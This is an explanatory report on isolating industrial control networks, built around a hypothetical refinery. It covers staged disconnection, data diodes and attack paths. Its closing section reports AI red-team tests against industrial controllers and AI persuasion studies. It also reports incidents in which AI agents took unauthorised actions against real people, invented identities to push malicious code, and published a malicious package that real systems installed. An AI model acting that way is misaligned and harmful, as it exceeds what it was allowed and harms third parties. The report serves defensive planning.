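The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on isolating vital systems, *CI Fortify*, distinguishes separation from isolation. A control network is physically separate if it shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the control network and keep working. A plant needs separation to achieve isolation, because it cannot unplug a switch that its control network also uses.

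The agencies set out six steps. An operator lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver its essential service, then identifies the customers who most depend on that service and how much they need. Next it groups its computers by importance and exposure, and records every connection to the vital ones. Finally, it builds points where it can cut those connections, and writes and tests a plan for doing so.

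The second step can considerably reduce how much of the plant must keep running. If Marsh End's only critical customer were an air base that needed a fifth of the refinery's fuel, the refinery might plan to shut most of its units in a crisis and run the rest by hand.

Shared services are the main obstacle to disconnecting in a crisis. Many companies run one set of servers for passwords, storage and time signals, and the control network doesn't work properly without them. The agencies tell operators to build local replacements. Some plausible examples from Marsh End illustrate how these dependencies would not all show up at once.

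| Shared service | What could happen after disconnection | When staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Servers that keep their disks elsewhere stop | Within minutes |
| Password checks | Engineers cannot log in | At the next login, or later if the computer remembers old passwords |
| Time signals | Clocks drift apart and records no longer match | After days or weeks |
| Digital certificates | Programs refuse to connect once a certificate expires | Possibly after months |

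A one-hour drill would reveal the storage problem and perhaps the password problem. The agencies recommend testing all vital systems together, since testing only some may miss a dependency, but they do not say how long the test should last. Marsh End could supplement short drills by listing the expiry date of every certificate and software licence on the control network.

### Five stages of disconnection

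Hutchison described full isolation as "probably the last measure of resilience". Before isolating fully, an operator closes its connections in stages as the threat grows. The joint guidance illustrates this with a fictional electricity transmission company.

| Stage | What the company cuts | A similar step at Marsh End |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to control systems | Engineers logging in from home |
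| 2 | Remote access from its own premises | Engineers logging in from the refinery's offices |
| 3 | All links between control systems and other networks | The historian's link to the business network |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other operators' control systems | A link to a neighbouring fuel depot |
| 5 | Everything that remains | A link to the pipeline that supplies its oil |

Suppose that complete disconnection costs Marsh End $200,000 a day and that a burst vessel would cost $500 million. Two weeks of disconnection would cost $2.8 million, which is worth paying if it has more than a 2.8 / 500 = 0.56% chance of preventing the burst. If the first stage costs $5,000 a day, two weeks of it would cost $70,000, which is worth paying if the chance is more than 0.014%. A vague warning could therefore justify stopping remote logins without justifying stage 5.

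The agencies want operators to define the trigger for each stage in advance. This is sensible because a manager would otherwise have to choose during a crisis between the certain loss from disconnecting and the risk of an attack that might never come. The agencies also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan, since the computer that holds it may be under attack.

### Virtual networks, diodes and USB drives

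A company can divide one physical network into several virtual ones. Each switch labels messages with a network number and delivers them only to ports assigned to that number. Access lists, which are router rules that set which devices may communicate, also divide a network without new cables. The agencies call such controls "minimally effective" at keeping vital systems apart and accept them only as a temporary measure.

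Both kinds of division are settings, so an intruder who reaches the equipment's management functions can rejoin the two networks by changing a port's number or deleting a rule. If Marsh End relied on these settings for stage 3, its isolation would depend on switches that the attacker might control. The agencies also ask operators to keep checking during isolation that no message can cross, because staff may reconnect something by accident.

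Many companies have not even got this far. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments are fully isolated, and that industrial equipment often shares segments with other business devices (Kovacs, 2026).

Data diodes could keep some information flowing during a long isolation, and the agencies say well-designed ones protect better than ordinary gateways. But the agencies also warn that a badly installed diode can harm operations, for instance by dropping the handshakes that begin a connection. If Marsh End's staff rushed a diode into the historian's link during a crisis, any program waiting for a reply would fail. The staff would need to install and test the gateway software beforehand.

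Disconnection also increases the use of removable media, and the agencies point out that the stations that scan those drives may stop receiving updates. Patching falls behind as well. An operator could therefore start a three-month isolation with up-to-date systems and reconnect them all three months out of date.

### When the intruder is already inside

Disconnecting stops an attacker from sending new commands but does not remove anything the attacker has already installed. Duncan Greatwood, the head of Xage Security, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that isolation "on its own is not enough" and that controls are also needed inside the network. His company sells such controls, but his argument is supported by CISA, which tells operators to assume in their planning that attackers already have some access to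 the control network.

This assumption is realistic. Volt Typhoon, which the American government links to China, had been inside some victims' networks since as early as 2019, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. Matthew Hartman, a security specialist quoted there, still considers evicting intruders the goal but thinks it cannot be the only strategy.

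How much disconnection helps depends on whether the attacker still needs the connection. The intruders at Petro Rabigh were still developing their attack when the first shutdown occurred in June 2017. Cutting the refinery's outside links that week would probably have stopped them from continuing, but the engineers blamed a mechanical failure and so had no reason to disconnect. Stuxnet would have continued after a disconnection because it didn't need an outside link. A more careful attacker could write malware that regularly contacts an outside server and starts the sabotage when it loses contact, so that disconnecting the plant triggers the attack.

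The Australian guidance of 2025 tells operators to rebuild their systems if malicious actions happen before isolation or begin after it, or if they doubt they can evict the intruder. It also tells them to keep tested copies of their software and settings offline, with spare equipment close at hand. CISA likewise wants staff to practise replacing compromised systems and switching to manual operation.

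Rebuilding works only from a clean copy. If an intruder entered Marsh End two years ago and the refinery keeps backups for one year, every backup may contain the malware. Engineers would have to start from the manufacturers' original software and check the controllers' programs against printed or write-once records made before the intrusion. Rehearsing the rebuild would show whether they can find those records.

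A plant that relies on disconnecting in a crisis must also notice the attack in time. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that attackers targeted at least 30 municipal water facilities in Minnesota in July 2026. Workers in the town of Braham discovered the attack because a pump had stopped. They disconnected the affected system, reloaded it from a backup and had the plant running again after 90 minutes. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. In the larger city of Plymouth, officials disconnected compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran those sites manually.

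Braham's water tower usually holds enough for two days, so its staff had time to notice the damage, find the cause and disconnect before anyone ran out of water. At Marsh End, the reaction can overheat in minutes, so the safety controller would have to act long before anyone decided to disconnect the plant.

The staged plan partly addresses this, because an operator can start disconnecting after a general warning, such as the outbreak of a war, without having detected an intruder. But some attacks come without warning. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that artificial intelligence is making attacks faster, and that this was among the concerns behind CI Fortify. The faster an attack is, the less a plant can rely on deciding to disconnect after it begins, a decision that an outward diode makes unnecessary.

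Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, said in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) that the initiative is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. By that description, crisis disconnection supplements permanent barriers and is a poor substitute for them.

### Utilities spread over hundreds of sites

Marsh End is a single site where staff can walk to every cable, but an electricity company may have hundreds of substations that communicate over a telephone company's network. Cutting that link isolates each substation from the control room as well as from attackers. The agencies accept that complete physical isolation may be impractical in such cases.

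A utility that owns its fibre can reserve strands for vital systems. Otherwise, the agencies advise treating the telephone company's network as hostile and encrypting everything that crosses it. They want a dedicated encryption device at each end, managed only from the control network, instead of the encryption built into industrial equipment. Encryption can stop an outsider from reading or forging commands, but it relies on software and doesn't help if the telephone network fails, so the agencies also suggest an emergency plan for losing the link.

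Manual operation is possible for a time but harder to keep up for months. Ukrainian engineers isolated substations by hand during Russia's attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016, though iTnews notes that they were improvising. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 workers, so 200 substations would need at least 840. A utility with fewer people would have to choose which substations to staff, and the list of critical customers would help it decide.

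### A link that is off until someone turns a key

Another option is to keep the plant disconnected by default and open a link only when it needs one. At Marsh End, the compressor maker's line could pass through a relay, an electrically operated switch. Turning a key in the control room would power the relay and join the two halves of the cable. After two hours, a timer would cut the power, and a spring would pull the contacts apart. On a fibre link, the same circuit could power the light sources instead.

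The barrier counts as hardware only if no program on either side can close the relay or extend the timer. A vendor's login that expires after two hours fails this test, because an attacker who takes over the login server can change the expiry time. The relay's contacts can also stick together, so the refinery should have a second relay in series and check regularly that both have opened.

The key prevents an outsider from starting a session, and the timer ends one that an employee forgets to close. Neither controls what happens during the session. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long, and a link of 100 megabits a second can deliver that in about 30 microseconds. An intruder in the compressor maker's network could wait for the next repair, or telephone the control room pretending to be the technician.

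Short sessions slow an interactive attack, which is a real obstacle to attackers who need to experiment but not to those who arrive with a finished program. An intruder could leave malware behind to explore the network and collect the results in the next session, much as GoldenJackal did with its travelling USB drive. If the compressor needed attention once a month, each exchange would take a month.

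A normally open relay also solves part of the rehearsal problem. Marsh End would run without the compressor maker's link on most days, so its staff would soon discover anything that depended on the link.

### Norsk Hydro's spring without computers

On 19 March 2019, malware encrypted computers across the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. The company announced that day, in *Hydro subject to cyber-attack* (2019), that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible. Its energy and alumina businesses and its Norwegian smelters ran normally.

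The business that presses aluminium into shaped parts fared much worse. Several of its European plants stopped temporarily, and Argus Media's *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019) reported that two days later its worldwide operations were still running at about half capacity. Restarting was difficult because the company could not connect to the plants. It used stocks to keep up deliveries.

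A week after the attack, Norsk Hydro (2019) put the cost of the first full week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in that business. In its third-quarter report, Norsk Hydro (2019) estimated a loss of 550–650 million for the first half of the year and only limited effects afterwards. The first week accounted for roughly half of that loss, and the worst was over by July, about 15 weeks after the attack. The company later raised its estimate of the total to around 800 million kroner, or about $90 million, according to its website. Insurance had covered 220 million by the end of 2019, according to figures in the company's third-quarter report and *Fourth quarter 2019*.

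These losses come from both the malware and the disconnection, so they do not measure the cost of isolation alone. The company also had to check every computer and rebuild the encrypted ones from backups, which had survived. Its experience is good evidence that some heavy industry can keep producing through a long disruption with enough manual work. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because the reported damage was to PCs and servers, not the controllers that ran the plants.

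Marsh End would probably resemble the smelters at first, since its process runs continuously and its operators could adjust many valves by hand. Once its storage tanks filled, it would have to stop refining unless it could arrange deliveries without the business network.

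## Which attack paths stay closed however skilled the attacker is?

A permanent hardware barrier does not depend on anyone noticing an attack in time. Its defenders also argue that it works equally well against any attacker, which is true for a single cable. It is true for a whole plant like Marsh End only if physical barriers also close the other ways in.

### The argument from physics

More skilled attackers find more software flaws, but no such flaw lets them send data back through a data diode, because it has no return transmitter. Waterfall's slides for the Cyber Security Summit (2023) state that no attack can come back through its gateway, "no matter how sophisticated".

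In Dakota Digital Academy's *A New Approach to OT Cybersecurity*, Waterfall executive Ginter argues that a control system can go from normal operation to sabotage only if attack information enters it, so every inward flow of information is a possible attack. A firewall inspects the flow and stops some attacks, while a gateway removes the flow altogether. Attackers can also get past a firewall that has no flaw. The methods Ginter listed in a 2013 talk included stealing a password and taking over the server that manages user accounts.

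The argument matters more for plants than for offices, because any change to a safety-critical system needs long testing. Ginter concludes that owners must choose defences today that will still work against attackers several years from now. Nobody knows how skilled those attackers will be, but Marsh End doesn't need to predict this if its barrier works at any level of skill.

In Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), Ginter asks whether readers would rather be 99% protected all the time or fully protected 99% of the time. A patient attacker can defeat both. If a firewall stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A barrier that is open for 1% of the year is open for about 88 hours, and an intruder can wait for those hours. Isolation still has an advantage if Marsh End's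 staff watch the barrier closely while it is open, because they choose when to open it, whereas the attacker chooses when to test a firewall.

### Limiting the damage instead of the access

Idaho National Laboratory's cyber-informed engineering programme, funded by the US Department of Energy, applies the same idea to the plant itself. Engineers assume a sophisticated attacker gets in, ask what damage could follow, and change the design to prevent or limit it. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* uses the word "guarantee" for what these changes provide.

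*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) describes three kinds of change. Marsh End could replace a digital part with a physical one, such as a mechanical thermostat that cuts off the feed. It could keep the digital part and add the thermostat beside it, so that either can cut off the feed. Or it could physically limit what the digital part can do, for instance with a metal stop that prevents the cooling valve from closing completely. All three would still work even if an attacker took over every computer, whichever path the attacker used.

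Reliability figures for digital safeguards can be misleading during a cyber attack. A thermostat that fails once in 100 demands will fail about as often during an attack, because the attacker can't reach it through a computer, but a digital safeguard with the same record might fail every time, because the attacker can switch it off. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach digitally.

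Hahn (2026), in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*, gives a practical reason to prefer limits that work against any attack. The number of simulations needed to test every attack sequence grows with the factorial of the number of actions. Ten different actions can happen in 3,628,800 orders, and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion. If engineers can show that a metal stop always lets enough cooling water through, they don't have to simulate each order.

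One objection is that many plants have replaced mechanical safeguards with digital ones because the digital ones are cheaper and more reliable. Ginter accepts this and proposes redesigning the digital equipment so that an attack cannot reach its critical part. This works in some devices but needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

### Is anything ever really isolated?

Eric Byres, a control engineer, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2013 that cutting a network connection just creates new routes, such as laptops and USB drives, which are harder to manage and as easy to infect. He quoted Sean McGurk, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity operations centre, who said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, the government had never found a control network separate from the business network. It found 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

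Kogan's *Why Are OT Security Myths Still Being Taught?* cites Dawn Cappelli of Dragos, who said in 2024 that the company had never found a truly air-gapped organisation in years of responding to incidents. But companies call Dragos after something has gone wrong, so well-isolated plants are probably rare among its clients. Automation World's *Air Gaps Won't Protect Your Operations* reports that Byres had never seen a truly isolated process outside the nuclear industry.

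These observations show that plants rarely achieve isolation, not that diodes fail. In *SCADA Air Gaps*, Byres called diodes valuable and denied that he was attacking them. He objected to relying on isolation alone, because a single defence is a single point of failure. Ginter had already conceded in 2011 that gateways are no "silver bullet", since insiders, patches and new connections remain a risk. The two men therefore disagreed less about the technology than about how much a plant should rely on it. Each also had a product to sell, since Ginter's company makes gateways and Byres was writing on the website of Tofino, a brand of industrial firewall.

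In a comment on Byres's article, Larry Constantine objected that every electronic diode leaks a small current backwards, and he expected one-way data links to be compromised in use too. The fibre has no such leak, because there is no light source at the receiving end to send a signal back. The comparison works better for the rest of the installation, where a shared power supply or a forgotten cable can carry signals back.

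### The five paths at Marsh End

A diode closes the wired path to any attacker, but only if the gateway is, as Ginter puts it, the only online connection to an outside network. That condition is hard to meet, given McGurk's average of 11 connections. If Marsh End put diodes on ten links and overlooked the eleventh, its security would again depend on whether the attacker was skilled enough to find and use that link.

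Norway's offshore industry has accepted the argument for this path. According to Ginter in *Offshore Norge 104*, the industry's June 2026 guidelines relax a requirement for a buffer network between office and control systems where one-way hardware removes the attack path the buffer was meant to guard.

An air gap stops attackers who break into the office network from going on to enter the control network, but it does not stop attacks that halt production by disabling office systems the plant depends on. Kogan reports that about 85% of attacks on industrial operations start with a break-in to the office network, and concludes that even a perfect air gap would not stop the usual attack. That conclusion is right only for attacks of the second kind. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 was a mixture of the two. Criminals crippled part of the company's office network, and managers shut the largest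 gasoline pipeline in the United States for six days because, Ginter writes, they were not confident that the malware would stay out of the control network, though a diode might have given them that confidence.

Removing every radio from the protected side closes the wireless path to any attacker. Turning the radios off in software leaves that path open, because an attacker who controls the software can turn them on again. Ginter's redesign is useful for equipment that needs a radio. His example is a rooftop solar inverter, which converts the panels' current into the kind the grid uses. In recent models, the same software handles the Wi-Fi connection and the safety functions, so an intruder could make the inverter overheat and catch fire.

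Ginter would add a second, cheap processor to the inverter. Only this processor could control the safety-critical parts. The original would handle the Wi-Fi and have no electrical connection to those parts, and the link between the two processors would be too simple to carry an attack. An intruder could stop the inverter from reporting its output or receiving commands from the grid, but could not start a fire. This design is a little weaker than having no radio, because some information still passes between the processors.

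Isolation only slows down an attacker who uses removable media. Byres lists some of the things a plant has to bring in: new control logic from a consultant, a patch for the program that displays the manuals, a recipe from the laboratory. If the recipe is just a few numbers, an operator can type them in and no file has to cross, but nobody can type in a patch. For logic and patches, Marsh End depends on staff who scan every file and use only approved drives, which is why Kogan calls an air gap "a discipline of transfer". Idaho National Laboratory considers such procedures cheap but less effective than eliminating the hazard or building in a physical control. The procedures also get weaker as attackers improve, because scanners miss new malware.

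The supply chain depends on people whom Marsh End doesn't employ. Wright and colleagues examined six standard methods of hazard analysis and found that none addressed the security of suppliers. Buying from two independent manufacturers is a partial remedy. If Marsh End had two safety controllers of different makes, and either could shut down the process, an attacker would have to compromise both. An attacker with an independent 2% chance of compromising each controller has a 0.02² = 0.04% chance of compromising both. If the chance for each is 10%, the chance for both is 1%.

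The diode comes from a supplier too, and somebody could hide a transmitter in the receiving half. The argument from physics would then fail, because it assumes that half has no transmitter. Marsh End can check for one by opening the box and measuring whether any light comes out of the receiving end, which is easier than checking a firewall's software. The inspection matters more than the measurement, because a hidden transmitter might stay dark during the test.

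An intruder who reaches the safety controller's cabinet needs a key more than a software flaw, but may need skill at deceiving or recruiting people to get there. Lampe and Gold suggest considering motor drives that engineers set with small switches on the device instead of through software. They acknowledge that this is "not fool-proof", but an attacker on another continent would need somebody on site to move the switches.

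An operator watching the equipment in person can also stop an attack. In an account on Google Cloud's website, security assessors describe planning a simulated attack that would override a plant's safety systems while showing operators normal readings. When they visited the plant, they learned that an operator had to watch the equipment in person during certain critical operations and could intervene by hand. They concluded that this rule greatly reduced the risk.

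Control Global's *The OT network community cares about data* (2022) argues that network security cannot make a process safe if its sensors are compromised or defective. A defective sensor is dangerous even without an attacker, but an attacker still has to reach the sensors by one of the five paths, so this is a reason to protect the sensors in addition to using a diode.

### Adding up the paths

Let pᵢ be the chance that a determined attacker gets into the control network by path i within a year. If the paths are independent, the attacker fails only by failing on all of them, so the chance of getting in is

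1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

All the chances in this table are invented for illustration. They assume that Marsh End has removed every radio.

| Path | Effect of isolation | Ordinary attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired network, through a firewall | A diode closes it to anyone | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wireless | Closed to anyone if no radio remains | 0 | 0 |
| Removable media | Slower, and depends on people | 0.05 | 0.15 |
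| Supply chain | Depends on suppliers | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Physical access, by an insider | Depends on people | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total with the firewall | – | 35% | 93% |
| Total with a diode instead | – | 8% | 26% |

For the ordinary attacker, the total with the firewall is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 35%. With a diode, the 0.70 becomes 1 and the total falls to about 8%.

The diode reduces the risk from the ordinary attacker by about 28 percentage points, to 8%, and the risk from the stronger attacker by about 67 points, to 26%. The absolute reduction is larger for the stronger attacker, but the relative reduction is slightly smaller, a factor of 3.6 compared with 4.5. The remaining risk is more than three times as high for the stronger attacker because that attacker is better at every path the diode leaves open.

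The paths are probably not independent, since one bribed engineer could open several, but this changes little here. The total chance can't be lower than the largest single chance or higher than the sum of them all. With the diode, the total is between 5% and 8% for the ordinary attacker and between 15% and 28% for the stronger one.

A more serious problem is that attackers blocked from the wired path may work harder on the others, and staff may carry more drives, as Byres warned. The diode would bring no benefit if the chance of success through removable media rose from 5% to 33.5% for the ordinary attacker, or from 15% to 91.5% for the stronger one. Some increase is likely, but one that large would take extraordinary carelessness.

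These totals are the chances of getting in, not of bursting the pressure vessel. Suppose Marsh End also has a mechanical relief valve that fails to open once in 100 demands but always vents enough gas when it opens. Even if every intrusion led to an attempt to burst the vessel, the stronger attacker's chance of bursting it would be 0.26% with the diode and 0.93% with only the firewall. On these figures, the valve reduces the risk of a burst far more than the diode does. But the valve protects only against excess pressure, so an intruder could still ruin equipment or stop production.

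### What an attacker loses without live control

A diode also makes the remaining paths less useful to an attacker. According to Ginter's 2011 article, the threats that gateways eliminate include attackers who use remote-control tools to move through a network. Such an attacker types a command, sees what happens and tries something else. If malware reaches Marsh End's control network on a USB drive, its makers can't control it that way.

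Suppose an attack needs 20 corrections before it works. Over a live connection, at ten minutes each, the corrections would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If they have to be carried in on a drive that enters the plant once a week, they would take 20 weeks, and if drives enter only with the monthly patches, 20 months. In that time the plant may replace the equipment, or someone may find the malware. A mistake can also give the attacker away. The attackers at Petro Rabigh could try again after the first shutdown only because they still had access.

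An attacker who can't make corrections has to get everything right in advance. If an attack has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the whole attack has a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of working. If better preparation raises each step to 99%, that becomes 82%. Skill can therefore partly make up for the lost connection. Malicious code can also act without live control, as Stuxnet did.

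An outward-pointing diode also gives an attacker more information for planning an attack than an air gap would. An intruder on the business network can read the plant's measurements in the copy of the historian there. Those measurements could show how quickly the vessel heats up, how the safety controller responds and when the process is running close to its limits.

The same data could show whether the attack is working. If malware inside the control network closed the cooling valve a little, an intruder watching the copy would see the temperature rise within seconds or minutes. The attacker would still need someone to carry the next correction in on a drive. With an air gap, they would also need someone to carry the result out.

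Marsh End can reduce this exposure by sending out less data. Its planners need only hourly totals to know how much fuel the plant made overnight. Analysts looking for early signs of wear need detailed compressor measurements, but not the safety controller's limits or the position of its key. Every measurement the plant holds back makes an attack harder to plan, but also makes some fault harder to diagnose from outside.

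## What do AI systems change for attackers facing isolated networks?

AI systems can now do some of the work that used to require industrial control specialists. In tests during 2026, they adapted an attack to a new controller, learned to operate unfamiliar equipment and drove simulated processes past their limits. These tests gave the AI a network connection to its target, which a data diode denies to an outsider.

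### Adapting an attack to a second controller

The security company Forescout tested whether AI could help write low-level attacks on industrial controllers. Its researchers already had a working attack that used a known flaw to run any code on one WAGO controller without a password. They gave Anthropic's Claude this attack, the firmware of a similar WAGO model, some analysis tools and a physical controller to test on.

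Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the second controller but could not run code on it. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, steered it away from dead ends and helped it analyse the controller's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Once the attack worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two programs for the controller to run. The researchers then asked for a tool to control the device remotely, and one attempt wrote to permanent memory and destroyed the controller.

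Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI. The experiment covers only one attack on one device, so it gives no success rate. It is stronger evidence that AI can contribute to this kind of work than that AI can replace an expert.

Claude needed many attempts and measured how long the controller kept running after each one. An outsider could not do this to Marsh End's controllers through an outward diode, but could buy the same model of controller, ruin several while practising, and send in only the finished attack on a USB drive. AI therefore helps most with preparation, which matters more when the attacker has no live connection.

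### From a network connection to physical harm

Running code on a controller does not necessarily harm the physical process. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could get from a network connection to lasting physical harm. An agent is an AI model that runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step.

The researchers connected four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four processes. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a temperature above 130 °C for 30 seconds. It had to work out which protocol the controller used and which variables affected the process. It had at most 100 actions and one hour. Five models each attempted all 16 combinations of controller and process three times.

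| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Overall, 75 of the 240 runs succeeded. GPT 5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions to cause the harm.

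In 98 runs, the agent never read any data from the controller, and 96 of those runs involved the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. This offers plants little reassurance, because GPT 5.5 still succeeded in 15 of its 24 runs on those two controllers. An unfamiliar protocol stopped the weaker AI models much more often than the strongest one.

In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant variable but could not keep the process in the harmful state. The temperature goal was hard because a protective trip forced cooling whenever the temperature rose above 135 °C, so the agent had to hold it within a narrow range. The processes were simulated, and the test had no operators who might have noticed and stepped in.

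The agents changed only the values that the controller's program uses, because the rules barred them from replacing the program. A switch that blocks only reprogramming would not have stopped them. The RUN position on a Tricon safety controller blocks both kinds of change. Marsh End's ordinary controllers, however, have to accept new targets from the operators' screens, so they depend on barriers that keep the attacker off the network.

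Zhou and colleagues also compared agents that could see different amounts of the process. Among agents that had changed a relevant variable, 64.0% of those with a fuller view reached their goal, compared with 44.2% of those with a more limited view. This supports sending less data out through Marsh End's diode.

### Getting from the office network to the controllers

At Marsh End, an outside attacker would normally have to take over part of the office network before reaching a controller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this stage with a simulated industrial attack called Cooling Tower. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model failed because it got stuck on the ordinary computing steps. GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder.

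By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

These networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), another set of simulated attacks, found that leading AI systems missed hidden ways in and triggered decoys, and concluded that they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". AISI had estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

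There is still less evidence about industrial networks than about office networks. *CritBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on digital electrical substation equipment, notes that most earlier tests covered only ordinary computing. However, the model's exact level of skill does not matter for a link protected by a diode.

Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models while breaking into several Mexican government organisations. According to Dragos, the intruder also used AI tools to identify and target an industrial network.

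*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warns that attackers are using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, including safety models. The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet and disguise their scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. Among other measures, the agencies recommend unidirectional gateways for historian connections where appropriate. They also warn that owners may not realise a contractor's remote access has exposed their controllers, a problem that a gateway on the historian's link would not solve.

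### More flaws to patch

Forescout says the newest models are finding software flaws "at scale". It also cites a May 2026 report in which Google described what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-written zero-day exploit.

For a firewall, the danger depends on how often attackers find flaws and how quickly the owner fixes them. Suppose attackers learn of λ exploitable flaws a year in Marsh End's firewall, at random times, and each stays open for d days. The share of the year with at least one open flaw is

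1 − e^(−λd/365)

If the firewall has one new flaw every two years and each patch takes 30 days to install, it is vulnerable about 4% of the time. If AI raises the rate tenfold, to five flaws a year, that figure rises to 34%. Marsh End could bring it back to 4% by installing each patch in three days instead of 30.

Defenders can use AI too. If the firewall's maker finds most of the flaws first, λ may eventually fall below its old level. But the refinery would still have to install the patches promptly, and it would never know how many flaws attackers had found but not disclosed.

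A diode takes the refinery out of this race on the link it protects, because no value of λ lets data travel inwards.

### Persuading the people who carry the drives

An attacker blocked by hardware may try to persuade an engineer to carry in a file or turn a key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On political questions, AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more on a 0-to-100 scale than elite debaters did.

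In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

This result does not apply directly to refinery staff. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger. Giving away 20 pence broke no rule, but an engineer could be fired for plugging in an unknown drive. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive AI may not be able to reach the people it is meant to persuade.

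The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The advantage might therefore shrink in a telephone call to the control room, where a caller can't deliver 300 words at once, and matter more in a text chat with a fake support desk.

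Most of the effect on people's views had faded at a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. That does little to protect Marsh End, because an engineer only has to plug in an infected drive once.

A single convincing e-mail might be enough for an attacker to reach an isolated network. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written phishing e-mails as realistic and not very suspicious, and more personalised e-mails tended to seem less suspicious. These ratings do not measure how many engineers would open an attachment or carry it across an air gap.

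Training staff to spot lies may not help much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. Marsh End would do better with rules that don't depend on anyone's judgement of a caller. For example, it could require staff to ring the compressor maker back on a number already in the refinery's records, and require two people to agree before anyone unlocks the safety controller.

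### Malicious code from a supplier

There is some direct evidence that AI agents can attempt supply-chain attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents were deliberately given internet access and ran without the developers' usual filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

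Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a separate attempt had succeeded. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Marsh End should therefore verify that its own network is isolated.

If the maker of Marsh End's historian used such a package, the historian's next update could contain the malicious code. Mythos 5 used a login leaked by one of the 15 systems to get into a company's database. An outsider couldn't use a stolen login this way at Marsh End because the diode blocks inward connections, but the code could still do whatever its author had built into it.

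Neither incident involved an industrial supplier. AI agents could plausibly compromise one, since many suppliers use the same public software, but these cases do not show how often such attacks would succeed.

### Malware that makes its own decisions

Stuxnet's makers had to build every decision into the code beforehand. An AI agent running inside the control network could explore it and make decisions on the spot, so corrections that would take weeks to deliver by USB drive might take less than an hour.

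*PLCBench* makes this idea more plausible because its agents started without knowing the protocol or the layout of the controller's variables. But it did not test an agent that had to hide on a plant's own computers with no outside help. There is no public evidence that anyone has sabotaged an isolated plant this way.

Size is one obstacle to running an AI model inside an isolated network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs powerful servers to run. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap USB drive, but it would probably be much less capable.

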